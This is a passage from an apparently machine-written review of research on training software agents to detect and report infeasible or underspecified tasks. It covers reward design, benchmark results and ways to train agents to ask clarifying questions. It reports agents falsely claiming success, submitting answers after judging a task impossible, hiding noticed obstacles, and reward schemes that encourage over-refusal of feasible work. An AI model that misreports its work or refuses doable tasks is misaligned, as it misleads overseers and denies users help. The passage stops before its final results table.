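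Judges designed for filtering can also be too strict to label tasks as infeasible. In one of Reflection AI's reviews, a model assessed each software task three times on each of three criteria, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject the task. If each of the nine assessments wrongly failed a sound task 5 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, the review would reject 37 per cent of sound tasks. A developer with several million candidates can accept that loss, but could not treat the rejected tasks as infeasible.

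### Tasks made infeasible on purpose

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by starting with a feasible task and making it infeasible. FeasiGen, the tool-removal method in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, began with 2,327 tasks from four collections. It kept only the 1,036 that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had all solved with at least one tool in common. This requirement largely rules out tasks that were too hard to begin with.

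Two people then independently checked a sample of 283 tasks, asking whether any remaining tool could do the job. They agreed on 95.8 per cent of the sample, but two people who label nearly every task infeasible will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. After discussing the 12 disagreements, they confirmed 268 tasks as infeasible, or 94.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 91.4 to 96.8).

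In 8 of the 15 mislabelled tasks, another tool could replace the missing one. For example, the method removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In 2 others, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The checkers recorded no clear reason for the remaining 5.

Some of the confirmed labels also depend on a rule in the instructions that forbade agents to substitute their own knowledge for a missing tool. Models still answered many of the altered tasks correctly. The researchers examined 100 of these answers and found that in 91 the model had not called any required tool. They suspect that models had memorized answers from the public collections. Some models may instead have answered from general knowledge, as a model can often define a word without a dictionary. Such a task is infeasible only under the rule, and training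 on it with that label would teach the agent to withhold a useful answer.

Puzzles can be labeled solvable or unsolvable with more certainty. In the number puzzle from *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, the player must use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into 24. A program tries every possible expression, using exact fractions so that rounding cannot make a wrong answer look like 24. If no expression equals 24, that proves the puzzle unsolvable, unless the program has a bug.

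The mathematics problems in the same dataset have no such proof. A language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, takes a problem it can solve, plans a contradiction and writes a new problem that contains it. The same model then looks for the contradiction. If it finds none, it is shown the plan and decides whether the problem is unsolvable. A model that got the mathematics wrong when planning the contradiction could repeat the mistake when checking it, especially after reading its own plan. The paper gives no human estimate of how many labels are right. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the trained models' weaker performance on contradictory mathematics.

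### What a wrong label teaches

Suppose a small model fails the ordinary `kernS` task eight times, and the developer labels the task infeasible. In a later group of eight rollouts, one declares the repair impossible, one repairs the function and six submit wrong repairs. If only the declaration earns a point, its advantage is +2.65, while the correct repair gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. The developer could keep running the tests and also reward the correct repair, but then the declaration and the repair would each get +1.73, so training would still encourage the agent to give up on feasible work.

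The opposite error occurs when the agent cannot write to SymPy's files but the developer believes the task is feasible. If one of eight rollouts honestly reports the problem and the other seven falsely claim success, then under UnsolvableRL's half-point penalty for declaring a feasible task unsolvable, the honest report gets −2.65 and each false claim gets +0.38. Without the penalty, all eight would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. The penalty prevents over-refusal, but it also makes every unnoticed infeasible task harmful. A developer who uses it when adding labelled infeasible tasks to an existing pool also has to check that pool for infeasible tasks already in it.

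Requiring an agent to give the right reason for stopping offers some protection against rewarding it for giving up, but not when the reason in the label is wrong. In the dictionary example, an agent could earn full reward by naming the missing dictionary, as the label does, without trying the search engine. If the error rate in the sample holds for the whole collection, about 55 of FeasiGen's 1,036 tasks are mislabelled. Yin's experiment with scrambled training material shows how badly a model can behave when most of its labels are wrong, but not how much harm a 5 per cent error rate would do.

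When no reliable label shows whether a task is infeasible or only too hard, a developer can reward the more modest statement "I could not repair this," which is true in either case. A failing result from the verifier confirms it, unless the tests have rejected a correct repair. CaRL's neutral reward for declining and UnsolvableRL's separate reply for problems beyond the model's ability both use this idea. However, the user does not learn whether to supply something missing or try a stronger agent. The reward can also make giving up too attractive, as in the collapse that Che and colleagues produced.

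### Does constructed infeasibility resemble the natural kind?

The easiest obstacles to construct may also be unusually easy to recognize. FeasiGen uses tasks that three strong models can solve, and the agent is told to assess feasibility before starting. Often it only needs to compare the request with a short list of tools. Feasibility is less clear-cut for coding agents, because an agent with a command line can often write a replacement for a missing tool.

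Natural obstacles can be much less visible. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, had to investigate to discover that the flaw in their task was useless. In tasks built from real repositories, the description, the code and the tests may not fit together because, as OpenAI points out, developers wrote the original bug reports and code changes for one another, often during long discussions. Removing a tool does not reproduce this mismatch.

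An agent might also learn to recognize how the infeasible training tasks were made instead of learning to recognize infeasibility. If every such task lacks an obvious tool, the agent can earn the reward by checking the tool list, and it may still fail to notice a contradiction or a nonexistent record. In the *AgentAbstain* benchmark, agents handled missing tools better than conflicting evidence, so training only on missing tools would give them practice with an obstacle they already handle relatively well.

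Unsolvable tasks can be built to look more like solvable ones. An unsolvable maze in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* looks much like a solvable one, and the model may have to search far into it before finding the block. The two conditions in *CUA-SWE*, with and without the screen, suggest a similar design for software. Without the screen, an agent on the gear task still has working code, tests and tools, but it lacks the drawing that specifies the correct motion. A developer could train on both versions, rewarding the agent for completing the work when it has the screen and for asking for the drawing when it doesn't.

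None of this work tests whether training on any of these tasks carries over to natural obstacles. UnsolvableQA's training and test sets contain the same six kinds of unsolvable problem, and the paper leaves tests on other kinds to future research. A direct test would train an agent on constructed obstacles, then check what it reports when given requests that had proved impossible in ordinary use. The test would also include similar feasible requests, to show whether the agent refuses work it could do.

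## Do agents trained on solvable tasks fail to notice or report infeasibility?

No published study seems to have trained the same software agent with and without infeasible tasks and compared what the two versions report. The closest test uses mathematics problems, which a model answers in a single response without tools. Several studies measure how agents behave when a task is infeasible, but they test finished models whose training data are mostly secret.

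### The nearest thing to a controlled test

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem had an answer in one version of the training data, while in another, unanswerable variants replaced 10 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the variants, for example by deleting a fact needed for the solution or making a condition vague. In one problem about subsets, it replaced the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers".

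Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, so declining was always an option. The model earned 1 point for answering an answerable problem correctly or for declining an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. After training, the models declined these shares of unanswerable questions (the first figure is for training on answerable problems only, the second for the mixture):

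| Model | Altered competition problems (per cent) | Word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 |

The smallest model hardly improved on mathematics, but when unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of the training data, its average refusal rate reached about 90 per cent, with no clear loss of accuracy.

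The 10 per cent mixture moderately lowered the other models' scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90 to 85 per cent on GSM8K and from 57 to 50 per cent on a set of 40 competition problems, but stayed at 72 per cent on MATH-500. Averaged over five answerable test sets, the four models lost between 2.0 and 3.6 points. With a 50 per cent share of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 10 points.

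A model declined 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions even though all its training problems were mathematical. But the answerable test sets were mathematical too, so it is unknown whether the model had also started to decline factual questions that have answers.

Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. Training on answerable problems alone lowered that to 8 per cent, while training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems raised it to 85 per cent. The 77-point gap between the two trained versions therefore overstates the damage done by training on answerable problems, which lowered the rate by only 22 points. The other 55 points are the mixture's improvement over the original model.

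The experiment changed both the data and the reward. When every problem has an answer, "I don't know" can never earn a point. Song and colleagues did not train a model on unanswerable problems without rewarding it for declining them, so they cannot separate the effect of seeing such problems from the effect of being rewarded for declining them.

They also did not test a pass-rate filter. They trained on every problem except the 300 set aside for evaluation, and describe no step that removed problems the models never solved. Models of this size fail many competition problems, so the answerable version must have contained many unsolved tasks, yet refusals still fell. This suggests that the drop does not require a filter. A reward scheme that sometimes rewards a guess but never a refusal is enough to explain it.

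Other limits affect how well the result applies to agents. The models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and Song and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's variants and found about 13 per cent faulty, so some of the training labels were wrong. Saying "I don't know" is also much less informative than reporting that a task is infeasible.

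### Later experiments on questions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer definitively, for instance because a premise is false or a necessary fact is missing. Two models tuned for reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. Both reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, learned to reason by imitating another model's written solutions, so the result is more directly about imitation than about reinforcement learning.

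Tülu 3, a family of open models, offers better evidence about reinforcement learning because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention on most kinds of question improved as the model learned from worked examples and then from preferences between answers, but declined in the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. On questions with missing context, which most resemble infeasible tasks, the sharp drop came instead when the model was imitating worked examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few such questions.

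The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, much as GPT-5.5 noticed obstacles without reporting them in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that such models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate mathematical solutions, then applied GRPO-style reinforcement learning on 10,659 problems with known answers. With an ordinary prompt, the trained model abstained on more of the AbstentionBench questions that called for abstention than the untrained model did, but it abstained on fewer when the prompt explicitly asked for abstention where appropriate.

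Two experiments from the discussion of rewarded reports included similar comparisons. Together with the others, they give this picture of training on answerable or solvable problems only:

| Experiment | Model | Unanswerable or unsolvable questions recognized before training (per cent) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, word problems | 7 billion parameters | 30 | 8 |
| Liang and colleagues | 3 billion | 9.4 | 4.4 |
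| *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* | 1.7 billion | 37.6 | 1.5 |
| *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* | 4 billion | 36.3 | 41.7 |
| Li and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 14 billion | 38.7 | 45.2 |
| Li and colleagues, prompt asking for abstention | 14 billion | 59.5 | 49.9 |

The share of unsolvable questions that the models recognized fell in four comparisons and rose in two, so training on solvable tasks does not always weaken the ability to decline. The tests differ too much to show whether larger models are safer. But none of these models recognized more than half of the unsolvable questions after training, whereas most of the models rewarded for declining did.

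Li and colleagues also improved abstention without rewarding refusals. Before the usual mathematics training, their model learned to compare two solutions to the same problem and judge which reasoning was more trustworthy. Compared with the usual training alone, this raised its F1 score on AbstentionBench by 5.6 points and its average mathematics score by 2.2 points. The F1 score penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions. Training on infeasible tasks may therefore be only one of several ways to teach a model when to abstain.

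### Agents on tasks with missing tools

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* provides the largest set of results on agents. It tested nine models on 1,036 tasks made infeasible by *FeasiGen*, a method that removes tools every successful agent had used. The prompt told each agent to check first whether the available tools were sufficient, and to reply "STOP" with a reason if they were not. The rate of false continuation, in which an agent carried on instead of stopping, still ranged from 23.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over four task collections. Agents did worst on τ-bench, which involves long customer-service conversations and on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1 per cent of the altered tasks.

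Agents that carried on also used two to five times as many tokens as agents that stopped. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

Some of these continuations did less harm than the rates imply, because about 5 per cent of the tasks were probably still feasible and models could answer others from memory. The paper's count of altered tasks that models "correctly completed" can't be used to separate good answers from bad ones, because it equals the number of false continuations (both are 223 for GPT-5.5). Taken literally, this would mean that every continuation succeeded, but the paper describes the same continuations as failures.

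The same models did much better when one model planned the work and another carried it out:

| Model | False continuation when working alone (per cent) | False continuation when planning for another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5 | 12.6 to 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3 | 15.8 to 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.8 | 2.6 to 4.1 |

The two models that continued most often when working alone were the best at stopping when they acted as planners. Their weights were the same in both settings, so their training cannot have removed the ability to notice a missing tool. The paper suggests that a planner has to list the required capabilities before any agent calls a tool, which reveals early that one is missing.

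However, the researchers tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks. A planner that stopped at every task would have scored a perfect zero, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal. The paper gives a combined score for feasible and infeasible tasks, but the feasible half comes from agents working alone, so it doesn't measure whether a planner stops too often.

Comparisons within model families do not clearly point to reinforcement learning as the cause either. Turning on reasoning mode lowered false continuation by 14.6 points in two medium-sized Qwen3.5 models but raised it by 4.7 points in the largest. In the older Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model continued more often than the 70-billion one and was more inclined to look for alternatives than to stop. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models as trained through repeated imitation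 and preference training, so an agent can apparently learn to persist in this way without reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### Agents that plan or operate websites

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) avoids doubtful labels by using 50 planning tasks with exact rules, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A hidden formal model determines which actions are allowed and whether any plan can reach the goal. Ten of the tasks have no solution. In one, the destination city has lost its only truck.

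Four models tried each task in nine ways. In six, the model wrote a complete plan at once, using different prompting strategies, and in the other three it acted step by step through tools. The models could always declare the goal unachievable, but did so in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9 per cent) on unsolvable tasks. Thirteen of those 32 came from one task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball. On solvable tasks, the models wrongly gave up in 1 of 1,440 episodes. A developer could therefore encourage these models to report infeasibility considerably more before refusing solvable tasks became the larger problem.

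The low detection rate is partly due to the test's rules. When agents worked through tools, a forbidden action ended the episode immediately, and this happened in about nine in ten of the unsolvable tasks they failed to detect. Some agents might have discovered the obstacle if allowed to continue. The models were also weak planners. The best one solved only 40 per cent of the solvable tasks through tools, and a model that cannot reliably find a plan will have trouble showing that none exists.

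The study provides little evidence that filtering unsolvable tasks out of training makes agents miss infeasibility. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.0, which they chose because these models had no special training for long reasoning. Extensive reinforcement learning on solvable problems is therefore unlikely to explain the models' failures, though the developers have not disclosed the training data. The paper cites an earlier test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognized 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking problems. That rate is still poor, but it does not suggest that reasoning training made the model worse at recognizing them.

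Agents do not always recognize an obstacle, even when they have enough information to see it. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped rollouts once the agent had that information, then asked different models for the next action. One group of cases had an unachievable goal, such as filling in a field that did not exist on the page. A judge model classed each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. If an agent kept searching without reporting the problem, its action was classed as incomplete.

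On these cases, the rate of hallucinated actions ranged from 34.8 per cent for DeepSeek-reasoner to 65.0 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o's rate was 59.3 per cent. The published averages suggest that an incomplete action counts for half a point. If so, GPT-4o responded properly in about 8 per cent of cases and kept searching without reporting the problem in about a third.

Results from two DeepSeek models are some evidence against the claim that training on solvable tasks makes agents miss infeasibility. DeepSeek-reasoner was trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, yet it hallucinated much less often than the ordinary DeepSeek-chat, which hallucinated in 60.0 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough, because some cases were too long for these models and the judge agreed with human ratings on only 76 per cent of a sample. Other differences in training could also explain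 the gap.

### Other possible causes

These results show that many agents continue with infeasible tasks, but not why. Developers rarely publish which tasks they dropped, so it is impossible to sort the tested models by whether their training data was filtered. Even if it were possible, the two groups would differ in many other ways.

The most serious rival explanation is that agents are rewarded only for success. Such a reward would encourage them to continue with infeasible tasks whether or not the developer filtered the training data, as the results of Song and colleagues suggest. Experiments that change the reward support this explanation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work in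 which rewards with three levels instead of two reduced hallucinations by 19.1 per cent. Both findings concern question answering, so the size of the effect in agents is unknown.

Imitation data could have a similar effect, because a model that copies thousands of completed tasks sees very few examples of someone stopping for a good reason. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suspect that training on open-ended conversation encourages models to fill gaps with plausible guesses, which would explain why an agent clicks a button that isn't there. Yin found that a model got better at rejecting conclusions that lacked sufficient evidence when it imitated examples of such rejections, but not when it imitated general reasoning. The content of the imitation data may matter more than the filter applied later.

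Instructions can also change the result a great deal. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention without a significant loss of precision. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the choice of prompt determined whether training appeared to help or harm. An agent that fails to report an obstacle under one prompt may be following its instructions too literally, and might report it under another.

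### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate the filter from these other causes by training the same model on the same pool of tasks and changing only the filter. The pool might contain several thousand software tasks with working reference solutions. The researchers would then make one task in ten infeasible in a way they can verify, for instance by removing write access or deleting a data file that nobody could reconstruct. They would train three versions:

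| Version | Infeasible tasks during training | Reward for a correct infeasibility report |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Dropped, along with other tasks that no rollout solves | None |
| Unfiltered | Kept | None |
| Unfiltered with rewarded reports | Kept | Same as for a correct solution |

Comparing the filtered version with the unfiltered version that has no reward for reports would test whether filtering makes agents worse at noticing or reporting infeasibility, and comparing the two unfiltered versions would show what the reward adds. Adding the reward to the filtered version would change almost nothing, because there would be no infeasible tasks left to report. Song and colleagues compared something close to the filtered version with something close to the unfiltered version that rewards reports, so they could not separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the reward.

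The filtered and unfiltered versions would need the same starting model, imitation data, prompts, harness and reward for solving a task. Compute is harder to match. If both versions produce the same number of rollouts but the filtered one replaces its discarded groups, its agent will train on more groups that contain both successes and failures, and so get more practice at persisting. Researchers should therefore compare the versions both after equal numbers of rollouts and after equal numbers of these mixed groups.

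The starting model should already report some obstacles, because training could hardly reduce reporting in a model that almost never does it. Researchers should then test each agent on infeasible tasks of kinds absent from its training and on feasible tasks that look similar. They would record whether the agent noticed the obstacle, whether it reported the right reason and how often it declined feasible work. They would run every test with and without explicitly inviting the agent to stop, and would check any passes on infeasible training tasks for cheating.

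The researchers would need about 290 infeasible test tasks for each trained model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of correct reports from 30 to 20 per cent, assuming the results are independent. The planning study had ten such tasks. They would also need several training runs of each version, because two runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently.

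With GRPO and a reward for success only, agents trained with and without the filter should report obstacles about equally often, because groups in which every rollout fails have zero advantage. If reporting dropped by a similar amount in both, the reward would be a better explanation than the filter. A clearly larger drop in the agent trained with the filter would support the claim that filtering reduces reporting. If reporting was low from the start and did not drop in either agent, the cause would be earlier training, and changing the filter would probably do little to fix it.

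## Underspecified software issues: drop them, or teach agents to ask?

The person who reported an underspecified issue could usually explain which behaviour they want, and an agent could then do the work. Developers mostly drop or rewrite such issues when preparing training data, but a few research groups have instead tried training agents to ask.

### One issue, two reasonable fixes

A user reported that scikit-learn ignores its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. A developer could reasonably either make the setting work or deprecate it and warn anyone who uses it, but the hidden test accepts only a warning with one exact wording.

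Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, call an issue underspecified only when the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. Developers fill smaller gaps all the time. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed information from tasks to see whether agents would ask for it. They excluded details that an experienced developer could guess, such as a default of three retries. One gap they did use was an instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean stripping that part, normalizing it or passing it on.

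### From human reviewers to automatic filters

Several of today's filters follow a review that OpenAI organized in 2024 to create SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks its engineers had labelled. Each of 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks then went to three of these developers, who rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

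By this standard, 38.3 per cent of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1 per cent had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks for these or other faults. It kept 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, favouring those that would take a developer longest.

These shares are high partly because an objection from one of the three reviewers was enough to count against a task, a rule OpenAI itself calls probably overzealous. But the review seems to have removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the new set, compared with 16 per cent of the original, and agents also did better among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. In later audits, OpenAI still found many faulty tasks among the 500 in the new set.

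Reviewing tens of thousands of training tasks this way would be too expensive, so developers have used language models instead. SPICE, a tool that Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues published in 2025, has a model label each issue's clarity and test coverage in several passes, then combines the results. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues gave three models an adapted version of OpenAI's rating instructions and kept an issue only if all three rated it clear enough. This filter removed 22 per cent of the tasks that had passed the execution check.

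Badertdinov and colleagues also compared possible judges with the human ratings of the 1,699 tasks. With the prompt they chose, human reviewers had also flagged 83 per cent of the issues that a judge flagged as underspecified, but the judge found only 10 per cent of all the issues the reviewers had flagged. With another prompt, a judge found 40 per cent, but the reviewers had flagged only 66 per cent of the issues it flagged. Three judges should catch more than one does, though the paper does not report how many more. Some of the missed issues may be ones that only one strict reviewer flagged. Even so, many vague issues probably remain in the collection.

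The chosen prompt shows the judge the project's fix and tests along with the issue. With a similar prompt that left them out, the judge found 24 per cent of the flagged issues instead of 10 per cent. An issue may look clearer to a judge that has seen the fix, which the agent never sees.

Different filters also find different faults. *PAIChecker* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a code change matches the issue linked to it, because a developer may have made the change partly for other reasons. Of 644 tasks that both tools examined, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281. Together they flagged 346 tasks, more than half, but they agreed on only 78. Two unrelated tools that flagged the same numbers of tasks would have agreed on about 62 by chance.

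Reflection AI's ambiguity judge can provide stronger evidence than a judge that only reads the issue, because it writes an alternative solution where practical and runs the tests on it. On the scikit-learn issue, such a judge could write a reasonable fix that makes the `copy` setting work and find that it fails the hidden test.

### Rewriting the description

Dropping an issue also discards the container and tests already built for it. A developer can keep them by adding the missing information to the description. For the `copy` issue, one sentence requiring a deprecation warning and giving its wording would be enough.

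The KwaiKAT team goes further and writes new descriptions from the solution and the tests. Badertdinov and colleagues offer a smaller fix for tests that expect particular names. A model lists the functions and classes that the tests use, with their inputs and a short explanation, and a developer can add this list to the issue. SWE-bench Pro likewise adds requirements and expected interface details to its tasks, but OpenAI's audit still found descriptions in the benchmark that omit tested requirements.

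Rewriting vague issues keeps more tasks than dropping them, but either way the agent sees only clear descriptions in training and gets no practice recognizing vague ones.

### Lucky guesses and absent users

The main argument for removing vague issues is that the verifier cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded choice. Trinh and colleagues make this criticism of coding benchmarks, and it applies equally to training. Suppose an issue has two reasonable fixes, the tests accept only one, and an agent picks one at random and implements it well. About half of the rollouts will pass. The update then reinforces both the fix that the tests happen to accept and the behaviour of choosing without asking. If the agent instead stops in one rollout to ask which fix the user wants, that rollout fails the tests and gets the same negative advantage as a wrong guess.

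A pass-rate filter would keep this issue, because its pass rate is near one half, which such filters select as ideal for training. The filter would remove the `copy` issue, because an agent will almost never guess the exact wording of the warning. It therefore tends to remove only the issues whose missing details are hard to guess. Only checking the description and the tests can find the issues whose missing details are easy to guess.

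Critics of removal can argue that real requests are often vague. In OpenAI's review of real issue reports, reviewers found more than a third underspecified. That figure doesn't show how often people give agents vague requests, because people wrote the reports for maintainers who knew the code and could ask questions. But an agent trained only on complete descriptions has no reason to ask questions, and if it is rewarded for passing tests, asking can only slow it down.

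Putting the vague issues back would not be enough to change this. In most training environments for software agents, nobody is there to answer questions, so an agent learns nothing by asking. A developer who wants to train agents to ask has to supply a simulated user, in practice another language model that has the full description. Without one, the developer could still reward the agent for stating which choice the issue leaves open, much as Abstain-R1 does for questions that lack a necessary fact.

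### Do agents ask when somebody can answer?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue to leave out much of the detail. It also simulated the user, answering the agent's questions using the original issue and a list of the files that needed changes. If neither contained the answer, it replied that it did not have the information.

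In one experiment, the agents received either the complete or the vague version and could decide whether to ask. A neutral prompt told them that they could ask if anything was unclear, while a stronger one said that asking was critical to success:

| Model | Vague issues with no question, neutral prompt (per cent) | Complete issues with a question, neutral prompt | Vague issues with no question, strong prompt | Complete issues with a question, strong prompt |
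|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Most of the models asked too little under the neutral prompt. The stronger prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4 considerably, but it made Llama ask about nearly every issue, even the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder did not ask under any prompt. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect its training is responsible, but they had no differently trained version to compare it with.

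The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked later would count as not asking. But the vague issues should have been easy to recognize, because they contained fewer code excerpts and error messages than naturally underspecified issues do.

When the prompt required them to ask, all the models fixed significantly more of the vague issues than when they had no user to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate on complete issues, and Llama 54 per cent. Llama often asked questions that were too general, such as whether any workarounds existed, while DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that a user would not know. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions per issue as Qwen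 3 Coder did from six.

HiL-Bench is a harder test, because most of its gaps become apparent only during the work. Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI took 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, and human annotators put three to five gaps into each task. Information is missing in 42 per cent of the gaps, ambiguous in 36 per cent and contradictory in 22 per cent. The agent can ask questions of a language model playing a person. If a question targets one of the gaps, the reply contains the missing information. Otherwise the reply is "irrelevant question".

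Four leading models of early 2026 had these results on the software tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Model | Tasks solved with full information (per cent) | Tasks solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps that the agent asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
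| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

The fall in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If the gaps were independent, an agent that resolved each of four gaps 70 per cent of the time would resolve all four in only 24 per cent of attempts. The share of gaps that the agents asked about is a better measure, but it was still only between a quarter and a third for most models. Many of the agents' questions were also scored as misses, though some may have been better than this suggests, since the simulated person rejected broad questions that a helpful colleague might have answered.

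Asking everything at the start would not solve the problem. In a separate test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11 per cent when it could read only the request.

Recognizing a gap did not always lead the agent to ask a question either. Trinh and colleagues found database rollouts in which Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing and reporting in GPT-5.5. The evidence from Trinh and colleagues is thin, though. Their 45 per cent figure for submitting despite clear evidence of failure comes from one category of failures with only 20 rollouts, in a condition where the agent had no way to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 40 per cent.

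### Training with a simulated user

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built a training environment called UserVille, in which one language model makes clear requests vague and another plays the user. They used it to train a 36-billion-parameter model on issues from SWE-Gym. To save computation, they only required the agent to find the functions that needed changes, not repair them. They left about one request in 13 complete.

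The PPP method combines the reward for the task with rewards for the quality of the interaction. The agent gains 0.05 if the user can answer all its questions from the original request. It loses 0.1 for each question that the user cannot answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do extra work, such as reading the code. Further rewards and penalties depend on whether the agent respects the user's preferences, such as how many questions to ask.

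Training raised the share of vague issues on which the agent asked at least one question from 50 to 100 per cent, while the share stayed low for complete issues. Its score for finding the right functions rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100. But a version that Sun and colleagues rewarded only for the task reached 56.8, so the rewards for good questions did not make the agent better at the task. They did make it easier to work with, as the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user rose from 43.7 to 75.6 per cent with PPP but fell to 42.5 per cent with the task reward alone. During training, the version without the reward for good questions asked more and more questions that the user could not easily answer.

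Trinh and colleagues rewarded questions more directly. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 HiL-Bench tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 others from that domain, then did the same for the second domain. The model earned 0.3 for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end it earned a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, but nothing for passing the tests.

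This scale favours asking questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.55 to the score in total, so a question raises the score on average if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new gap. Yet training improved the accuracy of the model's questions as well as the number of gaps it found. The trained model also solved more tasks, although with 30 test tasks in each domain, one task changes the success rate by 3.3 points. Because every task had gaps, the experiment does not show whether the trained model would ask needless questions when a user's request was complete.

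A pass-rate filter can also remove useful tasks, such as those in HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues admitted a task only if reference models solved it at most 5 per cent of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90 per cent with full information. If a developer measured pass rates in the usual environment, where nobody answers questions, a filter would drop most of these tasks as unsolved, even though they are solvable and training on them taught a model to ask.

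Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions before a second, unchanged model attempted the repair. Testing every set of questions by running the coding agent would have been too expensive, so they rewarded CLARITI for questions that were specific to the issue, not already answered by it, answerable by the user, and aimed at information useful for repairs. To measure usefulness, they removed different kinds of information from issues and checked how often the agent still succeeded. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure seemed to matter most, though the differences between kinds were uncertain.

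The results on 250 vague issues were:

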